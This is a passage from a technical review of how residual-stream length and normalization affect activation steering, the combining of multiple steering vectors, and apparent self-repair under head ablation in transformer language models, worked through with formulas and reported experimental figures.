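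*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) also concludes from interventions on eighteen models that direction, not magnitude, drives behaviour. It supports this with a theoretical argument that a vector with thousands of roughly normal coordinates has an almost constant length, so only its direction can carry information. This argument is weaker than the interventions, because the length would vary by about 1.1% for 4096 independent normal coordinates, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva measured 8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4096 coordinates.

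### Six ways of reaching the same angle

If concepts lie in a state's direction, does it help to keep its length fixed when steering? Aparin and Gaintseva compared six steering methods that all move the state within the same plane. In the table, s is the steering vector scaled to unit length, r is the state's length, v is the unit vector along the state's component orthogonal to s, and γ is the target cosine between the steered state and s.

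| Method | Steered state | Length | Cosine with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | x + αs | changes | varies by token |
| Rescaled addition | x + αs, scaled back to length r | kept | varies by token |
| Matched addition | x + αs, with α set for each token | changes | γ |
| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | kept | γ |
| Fixed rotation | x turned towards s by a fixed angle | kept | varies by token |
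| Scaled spherical steering | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | multiplied by β | γ |

Matched addition needs a different α for each token. For a state that starts at cosine c it is

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Matched addition changes the state only along s, so the part orthogonal to s keeps its length, and the total length is multiplied by √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)). For a state that starts orthogonal to s, this factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. Matched addition is therefore scaled spherical steering with a β that increases with strength.

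The team computed each steering vector as a difference of means over 256 pairs of completions and applied it at three-quarters of the model's depth. For methods whose cosine varies by token, they searched for the setting that made the mean cosine equal the target. They then measured the steering's effect on the task, the steered model's accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, and the ratio of its perplexity to the unsteered model's on 200 Wikipedia passages.

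At low γ, spherical steering and matched addition performed similarly. At high γ, spherical steering had much higher perplexity and usually lower MMLU accuracy, even though both methods gave the next block exactly the same input. Scaled spherical steering further isolates the effect of length, because only β changes within each row below.

| γ | Perplexity multiple, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change at β = 1.0 (points) |
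|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 |

At γ = 0.7, making the state 20% longer (β = 1.2) reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and this length gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. The task score moved by at most 2.5 points across the four values of β. In the 70-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 453 times the baseline to 282 times.

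These improvements are large, but they are improvements to text that is already unusable. A model at 83.5 times its normal perplexity is useless. At γ = 0.3, steering already achieves nearly all of the task gain, and the length of the state makes almost no difference. The table therefore tells us something about the mechanism, but I would not read it as practical advice to lengthen states.

### Why a longer state is more stable

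Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state's length limits how much information it can hold, so a strong concept added at a fixed length leaves less room for everything else. Normalization rules out the simplest version of this idea, because the next block receives the same vector for every β, with the concept and everything else in the same proportion. Raising β to 1.2 only makes the later writes, which here come from the last quarter of the network, smaller relative to the state.

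That equivalence suggests another explanation, which the experiment did not test. After a small turn (γ = 0.1), the later writes still improve the prediction, and shrinking them slightly raises perplexity. After a large turn, the later blocks receive inputs unlike their training inputs, so their writes worsen the prediction and shrinking them helps. The best β at high γ was the largest one tried, so the sweep does not show where the benefit ends. It must end somewhere, because a very large β would in effect remove the last quarter of the network.

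Two other comparisons limit how much can be attributed to length. Plain and rescaled addition had similar perplexity throughout, although rescaling undoes all of the lengthening. Rescaled addition also did much better than fixed rotation at high strength, although both preserve length. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the spread of cosines across tokens matters too. The first token may be part of the reason, because its state is so long that addition with a fixed α hardly turns it, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other state. Other tokens attend to it heavily, so turning it could damage the whole text.

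The angle by which a state turns is a poor predictor of damage. Steering an orthogonal state to γ = 0.7 turns it by 44 degrees. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard turns the state at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and barely changes its length. But the typo's effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, whereas steering turns every token towards the same vector. Damage also depends on what happens to the part of the state orthogonal to that vector. When Aparin and Gaintseva tilted this part by 0.2 radians (11 degrees), keeping length and γ fixed, perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23%.

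Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes of direction and length without steering toward any concept. They rotated states in random directions, or stretched and shrank them, and matched the distance that each state moved. Their main model was Pythia-410M, which uses LayerNorm and whose middle-layer states are 15 to 25 units long. For a displacement of 1 unit, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and a change of length raised it by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. At 20 units the ratio was only 1.4. The large ratio at small displacements is unsurprising, because normalization removes a pure change of length before the next block processes the state.

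Subject–verb agreement showed the opposite pattern. At a displacement of 5, changing the length cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. Changing the length alters the balance between earlier and later writes, and agreement may depend on that balance. However, the intervention was harsh, because Vardhan and Teja repeated it at eight successive layers, choosing at random whether to stretch or shrink. The same pattern also appeared in Pythia-1.4B, but RMSNorm models behaved differently, so it is not a general property of normalized networks.

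### When a few coordinates make up most of the length

So far the length has been a property of the whole state. In many models, though, a handful of coordinates account for most of it. Let one coordinate have the value a, and let E be the sum of the squares of all the others. Without the large coordinate, RMSNorm would divide the others by √(E/d). With it, the denominator is √((E + a²)/d). The large coordinate therefore multiplies the normalized value of every other coordinate by

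ρ = 1 / √(1 + a²/E)

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) derive this factor in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* and show that LayerNorm gives nearly the same one. Centering shifts all the other coordinates equally, so it preserves the differences between them. The division then shrinks those differences.

Take a state with 4096 coordinates, all of size 1 except one. The ordinary coordinates together have a length of 64.

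| Value of the large coordinate | Its share of the squared length | Factor ρ on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.00 |
| 64 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 200 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 1000 | 99.6% | 0.06 |

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect in video diffusion transformers, which generate a video by removing noise step by step. In each of their four models, one coordinate peaked at 58 to 110 times the average peak. They edited this coordinate after one block of Wan2.1-1.3B, whose states have 1536 coordinates, at tokens of the first frame and along the edges of later frames. They then measured what the next block added to the states, across 100 paired generations.

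Setting the coordinate to zero made the next block's writes at those tokens 1.3 to 1.5 times their normal size. Setting it to 2.5 times its largest value across the video's tokens reduced the attention write to 0.50 of normal and the MLP write to 0.52. These results fit the formula reasonably well. If the writes scale with the ordinary coordinates, the increase on erasure implies that a²/E was between 0.69 and 1.25, so multiplying a by 2.5 should reduce the writes to between 0.51 and 0.56 of normal. The check is rough because blocks are not linear and many of the edited tokens started below the maximum.

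At unedited tokens inside the frames, the MLP writes hardly changed, as expected when every token has its own denominator. The attention writes at these tokens were 1.07 times normal after erasure and 0.89 times normal after enlargement, because attention carries information from the edited tokens. Enlarging the coordinate early in generation also improved the videos slightly, raising the total score on the VBench benchmark by 0.11 to 0.37 points out of 100. Editing an ordinary coordinate in the same way did not improve them.

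### Massive activations in language models

Sun and colleagues described such coordinates in language models in 2024 and named them *massive activations*. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they can be 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as typical values in the same layer. They may also stay nearly constant across inputs. They usually occur at a few tokens, especially the first, that receive heavy attention from the other tokens.

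*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes these spikes from *residual sinks*, fixed coordinates that are large at almost every token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has both. Two coordinates of its first token exceed 1000, and one of them is also large at most other tokens. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, whose designers changed the attention mechanism, have no prominent massive activations but still have residual sinks. Residual sinks matter more for steering because they enter the normalization denominator at the tokens where people usually steer.

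Qiu and colleagues argue that models use these outlier coordinates to control the denominator. The learned gains support this, since the gain on an outlier coordinate can be as low as 0.006, against an average near 1. The coordinate therefore contributes fully to the denominator but is then almost removed from the block's input.

They also trained 2-billion-parameter models to test the effect of removing the outliers. The standard model's largest activation was about 6,000, and its final loss was 1.964. Replacing the normalization layers with a function that treats each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 73 but raised the loss to 2.216. That model trained stably only at a much lower learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. When the normalization layers were kept, clipping activations at 100 made training diverge, and clipping at 1,000 raised the loss slightly, to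 1.970. The most persuasive result came from adding an explicit gate after each RMSNorm, which gave the model another way to rescale its input. In a model with gated attention, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the spikes to one layer, where unusually large RMSNorm gains and MLP weights line up and amplify a particular token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single coordinate of that MLP's input controls whether the spike appears. Once this coordinate passes a threshold, a few columns of the MLP's output matrix dominate its output, and these columns have the shape of the spike. A steering vector added before that layer could therefore create or remove a massive activation by shifting that one coordinate, which would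 greatly change every later denominator.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes that training produces long states because they help limit large gradients. Tokens that attract heavy attention also collect large gradients, and a longer state lowers the maximum factor by which RMSNorm can scale these gradients on their way back to earlier layers.

### A layer where steering vectors lost their effect

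A normalization layer can also weaken a steering vector at one depth. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained one vector at a time, each at a single layer, and kept the model's weights fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to between 35 and 40% at most layers. Vectors at two layers near the end did far worse than those at neighbouring layers.

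| Layer whose output received the vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5% |
| 23 | 20.9% |
| 24 | 21.1% |
| 25 | 38.2% |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance recovered once they inserted the vector after layer 25's input normalization. They conclude that this normalization limits the vector's effect but do not explain how.

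A large denominator could shrink the vector, or small gains could suppress its important coordinates. A longer vector would overcome either obstacle, so the result also depends on how long a vector training could find. Moving the insertion point also changes the route, because a vector added after the norm enters only the attention block, while one added before it also travels along the skip path. The norm does not block steering in general, since the effects of vectors from layer 22 and earlier also have to pass through it, after other blocks have transformed them. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the dip was smaller (31.4% and 33.4%, against 37.1% and 40.8% for the neighbours). There was no comparable dip in the same part of Llama-3.1-8B.

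### Strength as a fraction of the state's length

The relative strength g is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the state's length, so it compensates for differences in state length between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes g as having the same meaning at every layer and in every model. With a fixed α, by contrast, Gemma needed a much wider range of settings than the other models to reach the same cosines in Aparin and Gaintseva's calibration.

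A fixed g sets the added vector's length relative to the state, but the final angle between the state and the vector still depends on the starting angle. At g = 0.5, a state that starts orthogonal to the vector ends at a cosine of 0.45 with it, while states that start at cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 end at 0.64 and 0.21. Matched addition and spherical steering correct for this difference by setting the final cosine directly.

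Neither correction deals with dominant coordinates. In the earlier example of a state with one coordinate of 1000 and 4095 coordinates of 1, a steering vector with g = 0.1 has a length of 100. If the vector lies in the ordinary coordinates, it is more than 1.5 times as long as the state's original component there. The steered state's cosine with the vector is then 0.84 within those coordinates, but only 0.10 across the whole state. When the gain on the large coordinate is near zero, the next block receives little except the ordinary coordinates, so the whole-state cosine makes the steering look gentler than it is. Liu's explanation for the early collapse of Gemma-3-4B relies on the same effect.

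When the intervention covers the whole prompt, a fixed α barely turns the first token's very long state, but a fixed relative scale g turns it about as far as the others. The steering still changes the length of the state. At g = 1, adding an orthogonal vector makes a token's state 41% longer, which has the same effect as shrinking all later writes at that token to 71% of their size. Measuring strength on the block's input, after normalization and gain, would account for the dominant coordinates but miss this growth, because normalization has already divided it out.

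## Applying two or more steering vectors together

People often want to change several traits at once, for instance to make a model both warmer and more concise. The simplest way is to add one steering vector per trait to the residual stream. The combined effect is rarely the sum of the separate effects. Each trait is usually weaker than when its vector is added alone, and the text may become incoherent. This happens partly because normalization divides the whole sum by a single number, so each vector changes how much the others are scaled. The vectors' directions may also overlap, and later blocks respond nonlinearly to their sum.

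### How orthogonal vectors weaken each other

Let a state of length R receive two steering vectors of lengths g₁R and g₂R, both orthogonal to the state and to each other. When the first vector acts alone, the dose curve gives its normalized size in the next block's input as g₁/√(1 + g₁²). The second vector lengthens the state to R√(1 + g₁² + g₂²), so the block now reads the first vector at only

g₁ / √(1 + g₁² + g₂²)

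Adding the steering vector (0, 10, 0) to the state (10, 0, 0) gives a length of 14.1, so the vector has size 0.71 in the block's normalized input. Adding (0, 0, 10) as well gives a length of 17.3, and both vectors and the original content now each have size 0.58. Each steering vector is 18% smaller after normalization than it would be alone, even though the two are orthogonal. With the denominator frozen at 10, each would have size 1.00 whether or not the other was there, so the reduction is an interaction effect of the same kind as in the opening example.

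For small strengths, the first vector's reading falls by about g₁g₂²/2 when the second is added. The loss is 4% when g = 0.3 for both vectors, and half a percent when g = 0.1. At high strength the loss is severe, because k orthogonal vectors of equal length can each have a reading of at most 1/√k. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) gives the same formula for an attention head whose output has two orthogonal parts, and notes that when one part is much longer, the other shrinks in proportion to the longer part's length.

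Steering vectors barely weaken each other if a few large coordinates dominate the normalization denominator, as in the models that Cheng and colleagues studied. In the earlier example, where the state has one coordinate of 1000 and 4095 coordinates of 1, two orthogonal vectors of length 100 weaken each other by only 0.5%.

### Overlapping directions

If two steering vectors have a positive cosine, adding either one also moves the state along the other. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) collects these cosines in a Gram matrix, in which an entry of 0.7 means that a push along one direction also moves the state 70% as far along the other. This effect occurs in the raw stream, before any normalization.

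If two steering vectors have cosine similarity ρ, and each is as long as the state and orthogonal to it, then adding both gives the next block's normalized input a component of (1 + ρ)/√(3 + 2ρ) along each vector. Adding only one vector gives a component of 0.71 along it.

| Cosine between the vectors | Raw push along each | Steered length | Reading along each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.38 |
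| 0 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.98 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 0.84 |

Raw pushes and lengths are given as multiples of the original state's length. When the two vectors oppose each other, their readings fall by more than normalization alone would cause. When the cosine between them is above about 0.37, each reading is larger than it would be with one vector, but the user can then hardly change one trait without changing the other.

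In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measured this coupling in Llama 2 7B Chat. They scored a trait by the logit difference between two answers and recorded how much that score varied as they changed the strength of a second trait. They compared simply adding the steering vectors with a method that describes the state by one coordinate per vector and sets each coordinate to a chosen value. For pairs of vectors with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, the score's average standard deviation was 1.51 with addition and 0.83 with the second method, so more than half of the coupling remained after correcting for overlap.

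Plain addition also coupled wealth-seeking and myopia, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.03. The standard deviation was 0.57 or 0.32, depending on which trait Ogasawara and colleagues scored. Overlap can't explain this, and the denominator doesn't obviously explain it either. If the second vector is orthogonal to the state, the denominator depends on the square of that vector's strength, so steering myopia up or down by the same amount should weaken the effect of wealth-seeking steering equally. But the wealth-seeking score had a range of 1.93 with myopia steered down and 1.20 with it steered up. The test is imperfect because the researchers scaled the two ends of each steering range separately, so +1 and −1 may be different raw strengths.

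### What later blocks do to the sum

Later blocks can make two vectors interact even when both reach those blocks at full size. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers partly undo what earlier layers write. The same correction appears in OLMo 2, whose blocks take the raw stream as input. It therefore isn't limited to models where RMSNorm removes the state's length from the blocks' input and so prevents them from scaling their writes to it.

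Interactions also appear without steering vectors. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), two cues in one prompt shifted three models' responses by 28 to 38% less, on average, than the sum of the separate shifts. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that patching a pair of layers in OLMo-2 1B can have a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. A smaller-than-additive effect from two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that the normalization denominator caused the shortfall.

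### GEMS and the collapse under three vectors

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) attributes the collapse under several steering vectors to growth in the state's length and interference between the vectors' directions. Its main experiments add three vectors, labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism, at twelve consecutive layers of the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B.

With plain addition, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15 to 22 at a strength of 0.05, to 100 at 0.1 and to 9,091 at 0.2. It then levelled off, rising only from 645,000 at a strength of 1 to 720,000 at 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proposition predicts such a plateau for a normalized network, so the plateau is the clearest sign of normalization's effect in the study, though Deng does not discuss it.

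At a strength of 0.5, the state grew to 3.4 times its normal length by layer 18. If its original content was still intact, the next block received that content at about 29% of its usual size. The probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. The state was only 9% longer than normal by the last layer, so a large final denominator cannot have flattened the output, and the flattening must have come from what the blocks wrote to the state along the way.

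Deng's evidence for interference is the cosine between the final state and each vector, which was 0.64 to 0.66 when that vector acted alone and 0.38 to 0.43 when all three did. Deng attributes the drop to the vectors' overlap (cosines of 0.74 to 0.87), arguing that the shared part accumulates and crowds out what is distinctive in each. But the shared part also counts towards each vector's cosine with the final state. If the state starts orthogonal to the vectors and they overlap at 0.8, adding three vectors that each reach 0.65 alone should give about 0.86, or 0.58 if they divide one total strength between them. The measured values are well below both. The normalization denominator at the final layer does not explain the gap, because a cosine doesn't depend on the state's length. The most likely cause is therefore a change in what the blocks write.

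The GEMS method changes only the attention block's write. At each of the twelve layers, it

1. removes from each vector the parts that lie along the current attention write and along the vectors before it, and scales the remainder to unit length;
2. mixes the attention write's direction with these new vectors, using weights whose squares sum to 1;
3. gives the mixture the length of the original write;
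4. blends it with the original write, most strongly at layer 14 and less towards both ends of the range.

The vectors' weights are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, so the method turns an attention write by at most 8.6 degrees. Adding another vector reduces the weight of the original write but doesn't change the weights of the other vectors.

Deng tested variants on 50 school mathematics problems and on Wikipedia text.

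| Condition | Problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 | 14.82 |
| GEMS | 49 | 15.15 |
| Without orthogonalization | 46 | 15.49 |
| Same blend at every layer | 48 | 16.08 |
| GEMS on the whole layer's output | 2 | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 | 25,173 |

GEMS solved three more problems, which is too few to show an improvement. Orthogonalization had a larger effect on how separate the traits stayed. Deng projected the change in the state onto three orthogonal axes built from the vectors. At layer 22 the projections were 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 with orthogonalization, and 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27 without it. The lengths of the attention writes were fixed in both cases, so this comparison does show an effect of overlap between the vectors.

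The evidence that preserving length matters is weaker. Deng calls length preservation a prerequisite for avoiding collapse, but no condition removes it alone. Plain addition also drops the orthogonalization, the layer-by-layer blend and the limit that the weights place on the dose. The whole-layer condition further weakens the case, because it preserved the length of the entire state and the model still collapsed. Deng attributes that failure to damage to information from the MLPs, but the dose may also have been too high. Turning the whole state by up to 8.6 degrees at each of twelve layers could add up to more than 50 degrees, whereas GEMS turns only one write per layer.

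### Four ways to combine tuned vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, studied 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, formal tone or frequent emojis, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first tuned a layer (16 or 20) and a coefficient for each vector, then combined pairs in four ways:

- **Orthogonalized:** remove from the second vector its part along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
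- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer, moving one of them down a layer if both have the same one.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its coefficient.
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to unit length, average them, and multiply by a coefficient that is the same for every pair.

Language models scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. Each cell in the table gives the average expression of the two traits, the change in that average compared with steering each trait alone, and coherence.

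| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 46.8 (−28.5), 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7), 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6), 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9), 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9), 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9), 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1), 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7), 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1), 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7), 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression. Only the unit-norm versions stayed above 75 in coherence, the threshold Subbiah and colleagues used for tuning. However, the methods apply the vectors at very different strengths. The tuned mean halves each vector's strength. If two orthogonal vectors were each as long as the state when used alone, averaging them would lower each reading from 0.71 to 0.41, while adding them would lower it only to 0.58. Much of the expression lost under averaging therefore comes from applying each vector too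 weakly. The unit-norm method uses a coefficient of twice the steering vectors' mean length, so with two traits each vector is added at about the vectors' average untuned length.

The unit-norm coefficient also stays fixed as the number of traits grows, so with four traits each vector gets half the strength it had with two. As Subbiah and colleagues added traits this way, coherence rose and trait expression fell. They suggest increasing the coefficient with the number of traits.

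The methods compared in the table are also not always distinct, because the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods became the different-layers method whenever two traits had different tuned layers. Using different layers does not avoid the shared denominator, since the skip path carries the earlier vector forward and every block after the later insertion receives both vectors. Subbiah and colleagues did not measure the length of the states.

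### ORBIT and steering after the normalization layer

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured how much steering vectors differ in length and direction. Among five personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, the ratio between the longest and the shortest vector was 2.8 at layer 7. Deeper in the model it was smaller, with values of 1.4 (layer 14) and 1.6 (layer 21). The trait with the longest vector changed with depth. For tones of voice at layer 14, cosines between pairs of vectors ranged from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic).

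When two steering vectors differ in length, the shared denominator lowers the shorter one's reading more. Suppose one vector is as long as the state, the other is 36% as long, and both are orthogonal to the state and to each other. Compared with adding each vector alone, adding both lowers the longer one's reading by 3% and the shorter one's by 27%. A trait that seems to overpower another may therefore just have a longer vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) labels pairs as constructive, dominant or destructive according to how far each trait's score falls, and any of the three causes could produce a dominant or destructive label.

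ORBIT builds a single subspace from the directions of all the target traits. For each token, it chooses a target direction that favours the traits whose directions the token's state currently points against. It then rotates the state's component in the subspace to that target direction, keeping the component's length fixed. ORBIT makes this edit at the output of every normalization layer that feeds an attention or MLP block. Because the edit comes after the layer has divided by its denominator, it cannot change that denominator. It can change later denominators only by changing what the blocks write.

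With two personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT averaged 4.03 out of 10, against 2.50 for plain addition and 1.76 without steering. It also beat addition in most other settings, but steering still weakened as more traits were added. The paper's measure of balanced improvement fell from 4.36 with one trait to 2.32 with two and 0.99 with three. Fixing the length also limits steering, because a vector that points equally at k orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 1/√k with each.

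Preserving length was not enough to steer towards two traits at once. Ghasemi and colleagues rotated states towards empathy and sycophancy separately and merged the results in six ways. Sycophancy stayed between 1.88 and 2.00, against 1.94 without steering, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44. They attribute the difference to the joint subspace, but ORBIT usually also adds a vector after the rotation, which they call a boost. Averaged over pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 2.13 without steering (plain addition at zero strength), 2.43 with ORBIT but no boost, and 3.51 with the boost at normal strength. Most of that gain therefore came from the boost, which is added after normalization.

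### Matching remedies to causes

A user who knows the vectors' relative lengths can correct for the denominator directly. For orthogonal vectors with target cosines c₁ and c₂, the required strengths are

gᵢ = cᵢ / √(1 − c₁² − c₂²)

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 requires a strength of 0.58 with one steering vector, or 0.71 for each vector when two are applied together. Reaching a cosine of 0.7 with both vectors would require a strength of 4.95 for each and would shrink the original content to 14% of its normalized size, so correcting the strengths this way is only useful for moderate steering.

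| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected strengths | mutual weakening through the denominator | overlap, later processing |
| Orthogonalized vectors | overlap | the denominator, later processing |
| Fixed length of each write (GEMS) | growth of the denominator | overlap, unless combined with orthogonalization |
| Edits after normalization (ORBIT) | the denominator of the block being edited | later processing |
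| Averaged vectors | none directly; it lowers the dose | all three, at lower strength |

No geometric correction removes the nonlinear response of later blocks. Training the combination could in principle account for this response, but the trained method MAT-Steer scored only 1.51 for two traits in Ghasemi and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 1.42 without steering and 3.08 with ORBIT.

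None of these studies isolates the denominator's effect. GEMS changes the dose along with the length, the preference study doesn't record lengths, and ORBIT differs from its additive baseline in where, how often and on which tokens it intervenes. An experiment could isolate the effect by adding the same two vectors at the same layer in two runs, one normal and one with every later denominator frozen at its unsteered value, and comparing the interaction effects. Replacing the second vector with a random orthogonal one of equal length would then show how much of the loss depends on how later blocks use its particular direction.

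## Removing a component and seeing the others appear to compensate

Researchers often judge how much a component matters by deleting it and measuring how much the model's performance falls. The drop tends to be smaller than the component's own contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies this effect, called *self-repair* because later components seem to make up for part of what was removed.

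The best-known case comes from a small grammatical task in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a logit difference of 2.57 between the two names and a direct contribution of 2.52 from the three heads. Deleting all three heads only reduced the difference to 2.29, although removing their direct contribution alone would have eliminated nearly all of it. The contribution of eight other heads, already known as backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

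Later components may cause this recovery by computing something different after the deletion. But some of it can come from the change in the normalization denominator, even if every remaining component's output is unchanged.

### How a smaller denominator looks like repair

Suppose one head added 5 to the first coordinate of the final state from the opening example, (7, 4, 4). Deleting that head returns the state to (2, 4, 4) and reduces its length from 9 to 6, which makes the other two normalized coordinates 1.5 times as large.

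Now let a token's logit be the sum of the first two normalized coordinates, which is 11/9 before the deletion. The head's *direct effect* is what its write adds to the logit at the original denominator, here 5/9, so direct logit attribution predicts a fall to 6/9. The logit actually falls to 6/6, a loss of 2/9. An experimenter who compared this loss with the direct effect would conclude that the network had compensated for 60% of the direct effect.

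Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Let S and S′ be the final denominators before and after the ablation, and ΔDE the change in the direct effect. If no other component responds, they show that

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives a simpler expression:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

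The last bracket is the logit that would remain if the denominator were frozen. In the example, that logit is 6/9 and S/S′ is 1.5, so the apparent repair is 3/9.

The ratio S/S′ multiplies the whole remaining logit, so a small change in the denominator can offset much of a single head's effect. For example, if a token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 1 of it, removing the head leaves 9. A ratio of 1.02 raises that to 9.18, which restores 18% of the head's direct effect. Because the ratio is always positive, normalization cannot change the sign of the remaining logit difference. If that difference favours the wrong token, a smaller denominator makes it larger.

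Does deleting a head always shrink the denominator? Let h be the head's write and u the rest of the final state. Ignoring later responses, the deletion reduces the squared length by

‖u + h‖² − ‖u‖² = 2 u·h + ‖h‖²

This is positive unless the write points strongly enough against the rest of the state. A head that mostly cancels other writes could meet that condition, and deleting it would lengthen the state.

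The change in the state's length also depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation removes ‖h‖² without replacing it. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from an unrelated text. This output may be about as long as the original, so the state's length would hardly change if both outputs were orthogonal to the rest of the state. Mean ablation inserts an average output, which is usually shorter than the individual outputs because they partly cancel. Rushing and Nanda expected some shrinkage even under resampling, because the output of a head that strongly supports the correct token probably points in a similar direction to other components' outputs, whereas a random replacement probably does not.

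One experiment measured how ablating a single head in the last layer of Pythia-160M changed the normalization denominator. It used the 2% of a million tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects. The denominator shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Pythia can also be used to test cleanly whether normalization alone can produce self-repair. Its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalization follows a last-layer head. Last-layer heads still showed self-repair. Zero-ablating one of them sometimes even raised the correct token's logit on tokens where the head's direct effect on it had been positive. The formula gives this result whenever the boost to the remaining logit exceeds the head's direct effect.

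### Where the estimate of 30% comes from

Before 2024, researchers attributed self-repair to the behaviour of heads and MLPs, and mostly studied narrow tasks or deleted whole layers. Rushing and Nanda deleted single heads on general text, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, and were the first to include normalization among the causes.

To measure how much the final normalization contributed to self-repair, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, using the original denominator for every effect. They attributed the remaining self-repair to the normalization. For each head, they again kept the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. On each token, they divided the normalization term by the head's direct effect and clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. The average across these tokens was around 30% in many layers of most models.

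The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of self-repair. These two shares can differ a lot. If a head has a direct effect of 1 logit, and normalization contributes 0.3 of the 0.6 logits of self-repair, that contribution equals 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

The cut-offs also affect the number. If half the tokens had a value of +50% and half −50%, the true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 25%. Rushing and Nanda found the unclipped ratios too extreme to interpret, and they treat 30% as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement. They add that one could almost read the 30% as the share of cases in which normalization restores more than the head's entire direct effect.

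Another explanation is that some neurons erase what earlier components wrote. Suppose a neuron normally cancels 70% of a head's contribution to a logit. Deleting the head also removes what the neuron was cancelling, so the logit falls by only 30% of the head's direct effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head offset at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. This kind of repair would still occur if every normalization denominator were frozen.

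The 30% could also be too low, because the accounting covers only the final normalization. A deletion that shortens the state also lowers the denominators of the blocks in between. If a block is roughly linear and receives its untouched inputs at 1.5 times their old size, its output from them will also be about 1.5 times as large. Rushing and Nanda's method would count this as a response by the block. Separating out this effect requires freezing the earlier denominators as well.

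### Freezing every denominator in GPT-2 Small

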